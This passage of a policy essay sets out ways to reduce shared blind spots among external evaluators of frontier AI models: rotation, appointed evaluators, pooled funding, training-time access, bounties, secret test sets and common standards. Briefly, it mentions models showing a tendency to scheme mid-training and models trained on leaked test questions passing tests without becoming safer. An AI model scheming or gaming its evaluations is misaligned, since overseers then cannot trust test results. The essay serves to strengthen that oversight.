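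**Rotation** costs less because each developer still pays for only one evaluator at a time. Suppose evaluators A and B swap developers every year, and each independently misses 20% of flaws. Both would miss only 4% of flaws that persist for two years. But the first evaluator to test for a new flaw would still have a 20% chance of missing it, and a developer may release several models before the other evaluator takes over. Rotation also doesn't prevent an evaluator from missing the same flaw in every developer's models if all the developers switch to that evaluator at once.

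The strongest objection to rotating evaluators is that it wastes experience. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who already know a developer's systems can respond to an incident faster. A newcomer would spend part of a short testing period learning how the systems work. Overlapping the outgoing and incoming evaluators' terms would preserve some of that knowledge, but would cost more.

**Having a third party appoint evaluators** would stop developers from choosing ones they expect to be lenient. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. Unlike any single developer, an appointing body could also see which evaluators several developers already share, and use confidential results on planted flaws to choose a pair with different weaknesses.

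American states are beginning to build parts of such a system. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut can select up to five expert organisations for a pilot that assesses AI systems against state standards. California will designate qualified organisations but does not require anyone to use them. Brundage and colleagues want a national body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends accreditation and help in matching evaluators to companies.

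These systems could increase overlap. A cautious official may appoint the best-known evaluator every time, and a list of five approved organisations is a small pool. Accreditation that favours people with similar training and methods could also exclude those most likely to notice something different. An appointing body would need an explicit duty to avoid shared weaknesses and protection from political pressure.

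**Pooled funding** means developers or taxpayers pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good and protect it by law from the companies under test. Steady funding would also let evaluators keep their staff. Adan and colleagues found that project grants can produce good individual evaluations but are poorly suited to maintaining permanent teams that follow a model through its updates.

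A fund mainly reduces the temptation to hide bad news. It could make shared blind spots worse if one committee decided which dangers to fund tests for. The fund might avoid this by reserving part of its budget for tests outside its priorities, or by paying two teams to approach the same risk differently. Some of that money would go to tests that find nothing, and the committee would have to accept that to search more widely.

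### Changing what testers can reach

**Deeper on-site access**, such as METR had at Anthropic, addresses blind spots caused by limits on what evaluators can see. Charnock and colleagues want on-site assessments to run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter. They also suggest involving several organisations when one lacks the necessary range of skills.

Apollo Research wants evaluators' access to extend back into training. As MINT Research describes the proposal, a tendency to scheme might appear halfway through training but no longer be visible in the final version. Evaluators would examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. They could do this during training without delaying a release. The agreed scope of the investigation into the Hugging Face incident excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

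On-site work takes up developers' time and exposes commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a cooling-off period before they move to another company. The cooling-off period would protect secrets but slow the spread of expertise. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff may gradually adopt their assumptions, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that the practice will make evaluation on developers' terms seem normal. Longer access would not help evaluators who still didn't ask about the relevant danger.

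**Open bounties**, by contrast, pay anyone who reports a new flaw, so they bring in people no developer would have thought to hire. The search for software flaws suggests that this breadth has some value, since 38 of the 265 flaws were found by only one model. But bounty hunters can usually test only models they already have access to, and they have little reason to look for harms the developer has not offered to pay for. Someone must also check every report, including the mistaken ones.

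Legal risk could keep careful researchers from taking part in a bounty. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect people who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practice. A bounty with this protection would usefully add to professional testing, but on its own it would leave a new model untested until release.

Secret test sets prevent a developer from preparing its model for the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an evaluator who sends questions through a developer's connection may reveal them to the developer. If those questions later enter the training data, the model can do well on the test without becoming safer. The same could happen if developers knew exactly how evaluators would score the answers.

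AVERI and Google tried a solution in 2026 with a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They put the model and AVERI's encrypted questions in a sealed part of a Google computer. Both sides first approved the code to run there, so that Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. According to MINT Research, the setup added less than 5% to computing costs, and legal agreements and code review were the greater expense. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify the system's security. Neither side published a safety score.

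Secrecy also hides a test's gaps from other evaluators. Two organisations could keep separate sets of questions that leave out the same danger, and neither would know. If every developer used the same secret set, its gaps would affect all their tests, and no outsider could examine it. A trusted third party could compare the topics in several sets without publishing the questions, or run each set on models with planted flaws and compare which flaws each set misses.

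### Common standards

Standards are the hardest case because they can make evaluators both better and more alike. Without a standard, a developer can choose a test that makes its system look good, and customers cannot compare results. But a mistake in a standard may affect every evaluator that uses it. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had different authors but were all written from one specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a faulty specification can affect both an AI system and the software that checks it, even if the two share no code.

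Suppose two independent evaluators each miss 20% of flaws. A new standard improves their work, so each now misses only 12%. But 8% of all flaws are of a kind that nobody who follows the standard can find, and the evaluators miss the rest independently:

| Evaluators | Each one's miss rate | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither follows the standard | 20% and 20% | 4.0% |
| Both follow the standard | 12% and 12% | 8.2% |
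| One follows it | 12% and 20% | 2.4% |

The standard improves each evaluator, so it helps a developer who uses only one. If a developer uses two and both follow it, though, the developer is worse off than if neither did. The best result comes from having one evaluator follow the standard and the other work differently, as long as their misses are independent.

The risk of shared blind spots therefore depends on what a standard covers. Rules about access and pay, like the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, can free evaluators to look more widely. Standard report formats are also fairly safe, and would help reviewers trace missed problems across developers. Requiring evaluators to use the same questions or grading model is much riskier.

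Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard process in which auditors choose their own methods and can change the scope when something unexpected appears. In practice, a fixed core of tests could give customers comparable scores, and each evaluator could spend the rest of its time on its own tests. That time would be hard to protect, because a developer under pressure to release a model will want to finish the core tests, and an evaluator whose own tests find nothing has little to show for them. A standard could require evaluators to report how much time they spent on their own tests and what they tried.

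The core would also need revision as people find flaws that it missed. If every evaluator adopted each revision at once, any new mistake in it would spread as quickly as the correction. If some evaluators kept the old version for a while, comparing results would reveal any flaws that only the old version catches.

### Reasons to keep shared evaluators

Replacing the current shared evaluators could make testing worse. Few people can test frontier models well, and a new evaluator with different blind spots may also have more of them. Suppose an experienced shared evaluator misses 10% of flaws, a newcomer misses 40%, and their misses are statistically independent. A developer that replaces the first with the second will miss four times as many flaws, while one that hires both will miss only 4%. New evaluators are therefore most useful as additions, at least until they find planted flaws as reliably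 as the people they might replace.

A shared evaluator can also apply lessons from one developer to the next. Apollo argues that detecting scheming does little to distinguish one company's product from another's, so an outside specialist can build expertise across companies more efficiently than each company could alone.

Confidentiality limits this benefit, but an agreement could let the evaluator turn what it learned from one developer into a test for its next client while keeping the first developer's name and technical details secret. Developers have a reason to accept such a term, because each would share the lessons from its own testing and could benefit from those of several competitors.
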